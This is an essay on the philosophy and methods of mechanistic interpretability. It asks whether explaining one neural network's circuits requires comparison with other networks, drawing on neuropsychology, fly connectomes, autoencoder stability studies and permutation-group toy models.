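Glennan uses Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone National Park, as an example of a mechanism that behaves regularly by historical accident. A geologist who wants to explain its eruptions studies the water, heat and rock beneath it. The explanation would still be right about Old Faithful if every other geyser on Earth worked differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses an example about a single planet, the greenhouse effect, to illustrate the parts of a mechanism.

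A network with fixed weights resembles Old Faithful in this respect. Each prompt is another occasion on which its circuits can operate, and researchers can supply as many prompts as they like. An explanation needs one circuit to do the same job on many *different* prompts, since repeating the same prompt produces only a trivial regularity. Researchers have to test whether a circuit does this, and the test can fail. Wu, Tonin and Cevher, for example, found two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small with almost no connections in common.

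Krickel's comparison can be applied to such a case without a second network, by counting sentences. In an invented example, a network completes 1,000 sentences and chooses the right verb in 900. Circuit A operates in 680 of the 1,000 sentences, producing 600 right verbs and 80 wrong ones. Circuit B operates in the other 320, producing 300 right verbs and 20 wrong ones. A meets the second condition because it produces more right verbs than B does. B fails that condition but meets the first, because it produces right verbs more often than wrong ones. Both circuits therefore help to explain how this network makes its verbs agree.

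Both of Andersen's reasons for wanting regularity can be satisfied within one network. If the same few attention heads raise the right verb's score in sentence after sentence, researchers can tell them apart from components that happened to matter once. The finding also supports the generalization that these heads will do the same in similar sentences the network has not yet read. Andersen's remark about neurons seems to require more than regularity within one network, but it contrasts one neuron firing once with neurons firing in general, and so changes the number of neurons and the number of firings together. Andersen describes regularity as "multiple occurrences in the actual world", which does not require the occurrences to be in different individuals. In *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, Andersen likewise treats mechanisms as explanations of whatever regularly recurs under certain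 circumstances.

Andersen's examples do come from whole populations: how neurons fire, how organisms inherit traits, how cells copy DNA. They reflect what biologists find worth explaining. A neuroscientist rarely has reason to care about one particular rat, whereas a company may offer a single network to millions of people. That difference affects how valuable an explanation of one individual is, but not whether it is true or describes a mechanism.

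Explaining one individual can still depend on knowledge of others. To explain Barthes's death, we rely on what trucks have done to other people, and a geologist relies on how water boils elsewhere. For a network, researchers can get the corresponding knowledge from the program, which makes each neuron apply the same formula to every input. They don't need to survey other networks to learn this. Describing larger parts takes more work. Saying that a head "copies names" is a generalization about its behaviour, which needs evidence from many prompts.

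Explaining how a network came to have its circuits is different, because each network goes through training only once, as a tadpole becomes a frog only once. Researchers can repeat the run exactly with the same seed, but they only get the same network again, and if they change anything in training to see its effect, they usually get a different network. A claim such as "training on text tends to produce name-copying heads" therefore requires a regularity across many networks. Glennan points out that every mechanism in an organism has an evolutionary history, but that biologists can explain how cell division works without knowing that history. Likewise, explaining how a finished network works is a separate task from explaining why training produced it.

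### Two aims for interpretability

Psychologists call research *idiographic* if it characterizes an individual case and *nomothetic* if it looks for claims that hold generally. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies these terms to language models. Suppose researchers find that head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4 together perform some function. Trott suggests that this list of heads might be enough for an idiographic purpose, since it maps the circuit in the model under study. It doesn't work as a general claim, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and another instance of the model may use different heads for the same function. A researcher with a nomothetic aim has to decide which properties of the circuit could recur in other models. Trott proposes several kinds of correspondence between models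 and tests two.

A general claim also has to specify the population of models it covers. Trott describes a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. A claim might cover instances that differ only in their starting weights, or instances that differ in all three, and evidence for the narrower claim gives little support to the wider one. Companies and researchers train models for their own purposes, so the models that exist are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where researchers have long drawn conclusions about humans in general from samples with too many English speakers from Western industrialized countries.

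Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain individual models, and agrees that generalizing to other models would then not be a concern. But Trott does not think this describes the field, because researchers appear to be looking for universal circuits. If similar circuits recur across models, the work becomes far more manageable. As evidence of this aim, Trott cites a passage from *Zoom In* in which Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table" of visual features that researchers could catalogue across models.

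The passage shows that prominent researchers hope for universality, which would save them a great deal of labour, but not that a finding about one network is unfinished without it. The essay's seven arguments about curve detectors concern only InceptionV1. So researchers in the field try to explain both individual networks and kinds of network, sometimes in one publication, and it is more useful to ask which a particular claim is about than to classify the whole field. For example, "Unit 4c:447 detects cars" is about one network, while "Networks trained on photographs develop car detectors" is about a kind and needs evidence from more than one network.

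Trott also concedes slightly too much. Even researchers who care only about a single model have to generalize, because they test it on some prompts and draw conclusions about others. Trott acknowledges in a note that findings might also fail to carry over from some prompts to others.

Trott also considers the objection that software may soon find circuits automatically. Researchers could then examine each new model directly and would have less need to infer its workings from an older one. Trott replies that a theory of what makes two models alike would still be a sign of scientific progress, and that researchers would need its vocabulary to make sense of so many results. These are good reasons for scientists to want such a theory, but they don't give someone checking one finished model a reason to wait for it.

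Explaining a kind may take a different sort of explanation as well as more specimens. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that a mechanistic model can directly explain what a particular system can do. To explain a regularity across many systems, the model must apply to all of them, so it must leave out details in which they differ. Averaging those details instead can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, a type of neuron might fire properly when the strengths of two of its channels multiply to 4. In one animal the strengths are 1 and 4, and in another they are 4 and 1. Both averages are 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a neuron built to the averages would not fire properly even though both real ones do. Fan, in *How to Explain Degenerate Mechanisms*, calls this the "failure of averaging" and describes how neuroscientists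 avoid it by building a large population of models that varies as the animals do.

### One patient and the normal mind

Psychologists who study brain damage have had to defend generalizing from one person to everybody. Suppose a stroke leaves a patient able to understand speech but unable to read. A psychologist may conclude from this one patient that people in general rely on some mental process for reading that they don't need for understanding speech.

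Alfonso Caramazza, who defended such studies in the 1980s, made the missing premise explicit. *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption* (Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito, 2017) quotes a later version by Caramazza and Max Coltheart, which holds that there is "no qualitative variation across neurologically intact people" in the cognitive system they use for a given kind of task. If that is true, two patients who now perform very differently had the same system before their injuries, and both can provide evidence about it. Caramazza and Coltheart add that ordinary cognitive psychology also needs this assumption. An average over fifty healthy readers describes how a person reads only if the fifty read in much the same way.

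Psychologists use the assumption both to generalize from the patient to other people and to estimate how the patient read before the stroke. Usually nobody tested the patient's reading in detail beforehand, so they compare the patient with healthy people of the same age. Researchers who ablate part of GPT-2 small can compare the damaged network with the original, so they do not need the assumption for the second purpose. They would still need something like it to say that other language models work the same way.

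Bartolomeo and colleagues illustrate the danger of generalizing from individuals to a kind with Leonardo Botallo, a sixteenth-century surgeon. In 1564, Botallo announced the discovery of a channel between the two sides of the heart, which he had seen in calves, pigs, dogs and humans. He had probably seen one of two passages that are present before birth and normally disappear in adults. The channel did exist in the hearts he opened, but he was wrong to conclude that it was part of normal adult anatomy.

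Several findings suggest that brains vary enough for the same mistake to happen in psychology. When people mark the middle of a horizontal line, most err slightly to the left. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues found that this error was larger in people with a larger bundle of certain nerve fibres in the right half of the brain. In the three people who erred to the right, the bundle was larger on the left. Experience also changes brains. As people learn to read, some of their responses to faces move from the left half of the brain towards the right.

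The injuries add further variation. A stroke damages whatever tissue one blood vessel supplies, which seldom matches the boundaries of a functional circuit, and it can disturb distant areas that look intact. Patients also differ in how much they recover and how they do so. Among patients with damage to the left half of the brain, those with a larger version of one fibre tract on the undamaged right side recovered more of their language. Bartolomeo and colleagues ask whether such differences arise after an injury or existed before it. If they existed before, they are direct evidence against the universality assumption.

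Much of this evidence concerns where things are in the brain, or how large they are, while Caramazza's assumption concerns the steps of a mental process. Two people could read by the same steps using slightly different parts of the brain. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against inferring a brain area's function from one patient's injury than against inferring how reading is organized. Line-marking is harder to classify, because the three people who erred to the right might have the usual mechanism in mirror image or a different one, depending on how much detail the description includes. Krickel finds the same difficulty in deciding when any two mechanisms are of one type, and leaves it unsolved. Bartolomeo and colleagues accept single-patient studies but want researchers to replicate them before treating the results as facts about people in general.

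### One fly and the types of cell in a fly

Biologists have been able to check a detailed description of one fruit fly against another fly. Before that check, a team had reconstructed about half of one female fly's brain from electron-microscope images, a dataset called the hemibrain, and sorted its neurons by shape into 5,235 types. Biologists had already identified about 7% of these types. The team proposed 90% of them for the first time, using evidence from one side of one brain.

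Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each cell type as a prediction and looked for it on both sides of a second fly's brain. The FlyWire project reconstructed that brain, which has 139,255 neurons.

| What became of the 5,235 hemibrain types | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly found in the second brain | 2,920 | 56% |
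| Found after merging or splitting types | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

Individual neurons were matched across brains much more often than types were. Schlegel and colleagues checked a sample by eye and estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a close match in shape in the second brain. If more than ten synapses joined two types in one hemisphere, the connection was present in the others more than 90% of the time. A single-synapse connection in the hemibrain had only a 42% chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of the other brain. Connections of more than ten synapses make up only 16% of all connections but contain about 79% of the synapses. The connection figures cover only types the team had matched, because connections between unmatched types can't be compared.

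So the first team had mostly described its neurons correctly, but about a third of its sorting failed. This was partly because the hemibrain stops partway through some neurons, which hid features that would have helped to classify them. The team also split groups when in doubt, reasoning that others could merge them later, but merging was not enough. When Schlegel and colleagues sorted one large set of neurons from scratch, using all three hemispheres, they got 114 types where the hemibrain had 146, and a third of the new types mixed neurons from several old ones.

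With only one brain, even experts could not reliably tell whether a difference between neurons separated two cell types or was peculiar to that fly. Two neurons may differ in shape in one fly, but whether they belong to different types depends on whether the difference recurs in others. Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which a cell type is a group of neurons that each resemble a group in another brain more than they resemble any other neuron in their own. More detail about the first fly could not satisfy that definition, though it might have supported the more modest claim that certain neurons in that fly resemble one another. The second brain did not prove that the 1,651 missing types do not exist. Schlegel and colleagues expect further work to recover some of them, though they think most were peculiar to one animal.

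Repetition within one individual can't replace a second individual for this purpose. The two halves of a fly's brain are almost mirror images, and the team treated them as largely independent samples. In the second fly, both halves had nearly twice as many of one kind of memory neuron as the hemibrain, which came from another fly. Comparing only the second fly's two halves would have suggested that its number was typical. The team could see that the number varies only by comparing the two flies.

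Schlegel and colleagues also used recurrence to judge which connections matter. They had no recordings of the neurons' activity, so they assumed that connections critical to brain function should appear in every brain. This is a sensible way to choose what goes in a general description of the fly, but it could mislead someone trying to understand a particular fly. In one hemisphere of the second brain, a neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from a cell type that doesn't connect to it in the other two hemispheres. A general account of the fly brain can leave that connection out. It may well have affected what this fly did, but nobody can test that now because the fly is dead. Researchers who found an equally odd connection in GPT-2 small could remove it and see what changed.

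## What full access to one network leaves undecided

Researchers who remove a connection from a network can see exactly what changes, but the result may fit several accounts of what the network computes. Someone could therefore argue that researchers need other networks to find out which account is right, even if they have complete data on the first one. Unlike the arguments about kinds and regularities, this argument applies even if researchers only want to understand one network.

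### Many explanations that fit one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual standards pick out a single explanation. It used a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

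Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each of these subnetworks could be read as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

The same neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its output is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) or (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The reading depends on which outputs researchers count as "on". The neuron is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

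The team also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Each formula determines how the output should change when one of its intermediate values changes. The team took two formulas, looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate values, and altered those neurons to check whether the output changed as expected. They found 159 ways to match the formulas' intermediate values to neurons that passed every test, including at least one for each formula.

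Part of this ambiguity comes from lenient tests. Running a circuit alone shows what it can do by itself, but in the intact network several of the 85 circuits may contribute to the output together. The logic-gate readings also allow each neuron only two values. Describing a neuron as counting how many inputs are 1 covers both the OR and AND readings and keeps the information that each leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify whatever it omits. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

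The team found the same problem in networks trained with different seeds and sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models, because nobody can list every circuit in one.

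A researcher might try to narrow the choice by keeping only explanations that fit several networks. This works if the networks share an algorithm, but the researcher would have to establish that claim, known as universality, separately. If two networks compute XOR in different ways, an explanation that fits both could still be wrong about one of them.

When two explanations disagree about some input or intervention, researchers can choose between them more directly by trying it on the network in question. If the explanations agree about every input and intervention, choosing between them changes no prediction. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. They suggest that people who want an explanation only for prediction and control may not need it to be unique.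 For a language model, the difficult case is when two explanations agree on all the prompts researchers have tried but differ on others. Researchers can separate those explanations by trying more prompts on the same model.

### New dictionaries for an unchanged model

The tools researchers use to find features can also produce different results for the same model. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature. An autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can train two on the same activity and compare their dictionaries.

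In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did this with Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They counted two entries as a match if their directions were at most about 46 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries used per text | Entries matched after retraining with a new seed | Share matched |
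|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched entries falls as the dictionary grows, although their number rises almost fortyfold. The largest dictionary also used twice as many entries per text and got no more training than the smallest, though it had 64 times as many entries to learn. The table therefore does not show how much of the drop comes from size alone.

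Peng and colleagues think the model's activity is built from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. On this theory, a small dictionary has to combine features. With room for one entry about pets, it learns a general pet direction. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general pet feature seems to disappear. With room for three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. As the theory predicts, about 73% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries.

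They also proved that if activity is exactly a sum of a few such features, and the features occur in varied enough combinations across texts, then no other equally economical dictionary describes it. This removes the ambiguity only if the features exist. The experiments support their existence for the common features, but provide less evidence about the 45% of entries in the largest dictionary that had no match.

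Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the unmatched entries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 entries. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

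The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Because they were active less often, the team removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable entries did much less damage than removing the stable ones, to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token.

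The unstable entries were also more than noise. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by one dictionary's unstable entries accounted for another's unstable entries almost as well as the second dictionary's own space did. In the same way, two surveyors can cover the same field with arrows that don't match, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. But the unstable entries spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so agreement about the space leaves much undecided about the features in it.

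To test whether crowding could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features. They gave 80 of them ordinary directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. New autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to make features unstable, though the team does not claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

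Each study kept its model fixed. The dictionaries differed because the method allowed several answers, which the researchers discovered by repeating it. If they had also trained a second GPT-2, differences between the two models would have been mixed with differences between the dictionaries. The number of unstable entries also depended on the type of autoencoder. An older design left fewer than 1% of entries unstable, but it reconstructed GPT-2's activity less accurately.

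Researchers can treat circuits in the same way. The circuit they find often depends on which examples they choose, as the resampling experiments on GPT-2 small showed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if the search includes it consistently. They prove, to a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the decision would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

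r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here p is the chance of deleting each example, and τ is the share of searches that must agree. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, then r is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.7, which rounds down to 5.

The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the ordinary methods and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of image. But a stable component can still be misleading. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile includes water, a water detector will stay in the circuit when five photographs are replaced. To discover the problem, researchers would need pictures of crocodiles on dry land, but they could show these to the same network.

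### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

A disagreement about some very small networks can show what helps researchers choose between explanations. For *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on tasks that included combining permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and each is called a permutation. Doing one permutation after another has the same result as a single permutation, so permutations have a multiplication table, with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Mathematicians call this kind of system a *group*, and this one is named S5.

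The network receives two permutations, a and b, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. The correct answer is their product, ab, which means doing b first and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task, training the network on a random 40% of the table and testing it on the other 8,640 entries. The network can pass the test only by learning something about how permutations combine.

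Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks use this algorithm:

1. Look up a square grid of numbers, called a matrix, for each input. Write these as ρ(a) and ρ(b). The matrices have to mirror the group, so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix of the combined permutation.
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. Add up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. This sum, called the *trace*, is the score for c.

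If c is the right answer, then c⁻¹ exactly undoes ab, and the trace is as large as it can be.

A set of matrices that mirrors a group is a *representation*, and its traces are its *character*. S5 has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination of them. The "sign" representation has 1 × 1 matrices, +1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation has 4 × 4 matrices, and its character is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The two characters favour the right answer as follows.

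| How the answer c differs from ab | Objects left in place | Standard character | Sign character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Two objects swapped | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Three objects rotated | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| All five objects rotated | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In the network studied most closely, these two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Replacing the real scores with a combination of the two characters reduced the network's loss, a measure of its errors, by 70%. Removing the part of the hidden layer's activity that carried the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 that comes from guessing at random.

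The second step was the least well explained. In the 119 neurons that handled the standard representation, the product ρ(ab) explained only 11% of the variance in activity, the separate matrices for a and b explained 77%, and 12% remained unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the output depends on the part explained by ρ(ab), and suspected that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying matrices with such simple neurons.

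Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 instances on S5 with different seeds. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and several learned representations with 5 × 5 matrices. They concluded that the networks share a general algorithm but carry it out with different features and circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for S5 and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They plotted the input to each neuron before the step that turns negative numbers into zero. For almost every neuron, the contribution from each permutation took only a few distinct values. The value depended on the permutation's *coset*, a class such as all permutations that send object 5 to place 2.

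One neuron helps test whether ab sends object 5 to place 1. Permutation b acts first and sends object 5 to a middle place. Permutation a then moves whatever is in one particular middle place to place 1, so object 5 reaches place 1 only if the two middle places are the same. The network gives the five possible middle places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for b, and the opposite values for a. The neuron adds the two values. If the places match, the values cancel and the neuron is silent. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and object 5 has not gone to place 1. The neuron is also silent when the sum is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases.

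There are 25 questions of this form, one for each pair of object and place, and together the answers identify the permutation. On this account, the neurons check for matches and do not multiply matrices in any recognisable way.

The two accounts have more in common than "completely different" suggests. We can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 wherever an object goes to a place and 0s elsewhere. Its 25 entries are the answers to the 25 questions. The standard representation is this matrix with one constant component removed. If a network scores each answer by how many objects it puts in the right place, the scores are the standard character plus one. We should therefore expect the output scores to fit the characters closely on either account. The accounts differ on how the hidden neurons compute the product, the step that Chughtai and colleagues had explained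 least well.

A later study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), concludes that both accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure. It unifies them in a fuller account, which it tests by trying to prove how accurate each network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains the idea behind such tests. Running all 14,400 inputs proves a network's accuracy on S5 but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights to cover many inputs together. For instance, showing that two values always cancel when the middle places match removes the need to check every pair of permutations separately.

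A short proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. If the explanation behind it is nearly complete, that minimum can be close to the network's real accuracy. If the explanation misses something, the proof has to allow for the worst that the missing part could do, and the guarantee may become useless. *Compact Proofs* also describes how small unexplained errors can add up in the worst case even when they do little harm in practice. So a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but failure to get one is weaker evidence against it.

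The unified account is a strongly supported explanation of a large fraction of the networks tested. Many of the networks for which no guarantee was possible did not fit the account, so they work in some way it does not describe.

Better tests on each network did most to resolve the dispute. Chughtai and colleagues already had 50 networks trained on S5 and others trained on six more groups, and their algorithm seemed to fit them all. Because they analysed every network in the same way, they could miss the same structure in every one. Stander and colleagues noticed some of that structure when they plotted a different quantity in networks of the same kind. The proofs then tested the fuller account one network at a time. The number of networks mattered for the claim that the account holds for a large fraction of them.

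### Features that turn up in many models

Researchers often argue that a feature is more likely to be real if it appears in several independently trained networks, because an accident of one training run should not recur in another. But some false findings come from the method of analysis, or from the images or sentences that researchers use, and those findings can recur in every network.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature is equally likely to be real or an artefact of the method, and that real features recur in a second network 80% of the time. If artefacts recur only 10% of the time, seeing the feature again raises the probability that it is real from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If artefacts recur 70% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. The strength of this evidence depends on how often artefacts recur, which a researcher can estimate by applying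 the method to untrained networks.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and measured how similar each model's activity was for every pair of photographs. They then summarised each model's similarities with 50 *dimensions*, each of which gives every photograph a number. One dimension might give high numbers to animals and another to red things. They scored how closely each dimension matched a dimension in each of the other models, correcting for chance matches. A score of 1 means a perfect match in every other model.

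| What the team compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained models with other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with other untrained networks | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

The untrained networks had random weights and covered 79 different designs, yet their dimensions recurred at least as much as those of the trained models. Mahner and colleagues suggest that even random networks impose some shared structure when they process the same images. Anyone relying on recurrence alone would have concluded that these networks had learned common features.

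The dimensions of untrained networks hardly match those of trained ones, so most of what the trained networks share cannot come from the images and network design alone. If a dimension recurs across trained networks and researchers also show that it is absent without training, that is good evidence that training produces it.

Recurring dimensions were also easier for people to interpret. Human raters could find no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. But how much a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to a model's own pattern of similarities (correlation 0.01). A researcher trying to explain one of these models could therefore miss a large part of what made up its activity by dropping every dimension that did not recur in others.

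Gerasimov and colleagues got a different result when they retrained autoencoders on the unchanged GPT-2. The dictionary entries that kept returning were the ones that mattered most to the model. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different kinds of model and measured importance differently. But it does make sense, because retraining a dictionary tests a finding about the same model, while looking in other models tests whether they have something similar.

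### Replicates, controls and known answers

People who say that interpretability needs other models may have several uses in mind. One is as *replicates*, further networks that researchers expect to contain the same circuits. The 50 instances trained on S5 served this purpose, as the second fly brain did for the cell types. Finding a circuit again in a replicate supports a claim about networks of that kind. If researchers don't find it, the original finding may still be correct, because the second network may work differently.

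Other networks can also serve as *controls*, in which the method should not find the kind of thing it found in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply, so stability distinguished the trained model from the random one. A popular automatic test did not reliably distinguish them. In that test, a language model describes each entry, and the entry scores well if the description predicts when it is active. Entries from the random network could still get high scores, which researchers could not have learned by applying the test only to the trained GPT-2.

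Other systems can also serve as test cases with known answers. The artificial data with 100 features showed that autoencoders can miss features crowded into a plane, and the team could tell only because they had put the features there. The answer was also known for the XOR network, which was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every circuit. Researchers also train language models to have a hidden trait, then test whether their methods detect it.

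Only a replicate has to share circuits with the model under study. An untrained GPT-2 works as a control because it lacks the circuits that training produces. Using a test case with known answers assumes that a method that works there will also work on the model under study. This assumption can fail, since an autoencoder that recovers 80 features in 32 dimensions might do badly with the many thousands of features in a large language model. A more realistic test case would help, even if its circuits were quite different from the model's.

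Researchers can reasonably ask for tests on other models to check a method, even when the claim concerns only one network. They would need these controls and test cases even if every network had its own unique circuits.

### Why training produced a circuit

Researchers need other training runs to explain why a network developed its circuits, as the permutation networks illustrate. Chughtai and colleagues followed their main S5 network through training. It learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. In between, it had largely memorised its training examples, and it answered new ones correctly only later.

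These measurements show when each part appeared, but not whether the order depended on the seed, the group, or the setting that discourages large weights during training. To find out what that setting does, researchers have to train a network without it.

The additional runs also ruled out the explanation Chughtai and colleagues had expected, that training favours representations with small matrices, which they considered simpler. The main network fits this explanation well, since it learned one representation with 1 × 1 matrices and one with 4 × 4 matrices. But many of the 50 instances learned representations with 5 × 5 matrices, although 4 × 4 matrices are enough to solve the task. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another with 4 × 4 matrices that performs better for the same overall size of weights. A researcher who studied only the main network could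 have correctly described how it worked but been wrong about why training produced it.

Mahner and colleagues asked a similar question about what makes dimensions recur across networks. They compared 23 networks that had the same design and training images but had learned different visual tasks. The dimensions of networks trained to classify objects or scenes recurred more in other models than the dimensions of networks trained on simpler tasks, such as removing noise from an image. Examining a single finished network could not have revealed this effect of the task.

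## How similar separately trained networks are inside

Researchers who want to apply a finding about one network to another need to know how similar the two are inside. Studies have reported everything from near-perfect agreement to none. Much of this variation arises because teams counted different things as a match, so the claim that separately trained networks are similar inside must be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

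### The claim and its first evidence

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the third of three claims, all of which they called speculative. They compared them to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives anecdotal evidence that separately trained image-recognition networks learn similar features. It reports curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same four networks contain "high-low frequency detectors", neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth texture on the other. These seem to help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A couple of simple features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the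 usual photographs of objects.

Olah and colleagues also said that better evidence that features recur would require researchers to characterise a feature well enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and then find it in many models. Similar responses do not prove that two neurons detect the same thing, because a neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same photographs. To show that circuits recur as well, researchers would have to check that the same pattern of weights connects the matching features in each model.

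The 2020 sentence leaves open how close the analogy has to be. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who trained the permutation networks, distinguish strong from weak universality. Strong universality means that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, as the permutation networks did.

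### Five ways for circuits to correspond

"The same circuit" can still mean several things. Trott proposes five axes on which circuits in two models might correspond. The table shows how they apply to *previous-token heads*, attention heads that attend from each token to the one just before it.

| Axis | What has to match | What a match would look like for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the parts do | Removing the head does similar damage in both models |
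| Development | When the parts form during training | Both heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | How deep in the network the parts are | Both heads are about halfway through |
| Relation | How the parts connect to others | Both heads supply information to the same kind of later head |
| Configuration | The geometry of the weights or activity | The weights of both heads lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

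Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that function is the most important axis and the others add detail. Position means a head's layer, not its number within the layer. The layer matters because a head can use only what earlier layers have computed.

*Induction circuits*, which continue phrases that have occurred before, are the best-known candidates for universality. If a text has mentioned "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" comes up again, the circuit raises the score for "Petrov". In most language models it uses two heads in sequence. A previous-token head records at "Petrov" that the token before it was "Anna". When the model reaches the second "Anna", an induction head finds "Petrov" by that record and copies it. Earlier research found that these circuits correspond across models in function, development, relation and relative position. Trott knew of no study that had tested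 whether they also correspond in configuration.

### When heads form, and where

Trott tested the development and position of previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of research language models with copies saved throughout training. The test covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, or 36 model instances in total. Trott ran each instance on ten English stories of about 1,000 words at 16 points in its training.

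An attention head divides each token's attention among the tokens read so far, in shares that add up to 1. Trott scored each head on a sentence of n tokens by

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

In every size of model, the highest-scoring head's score rose from low to high at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the model had been trained on about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

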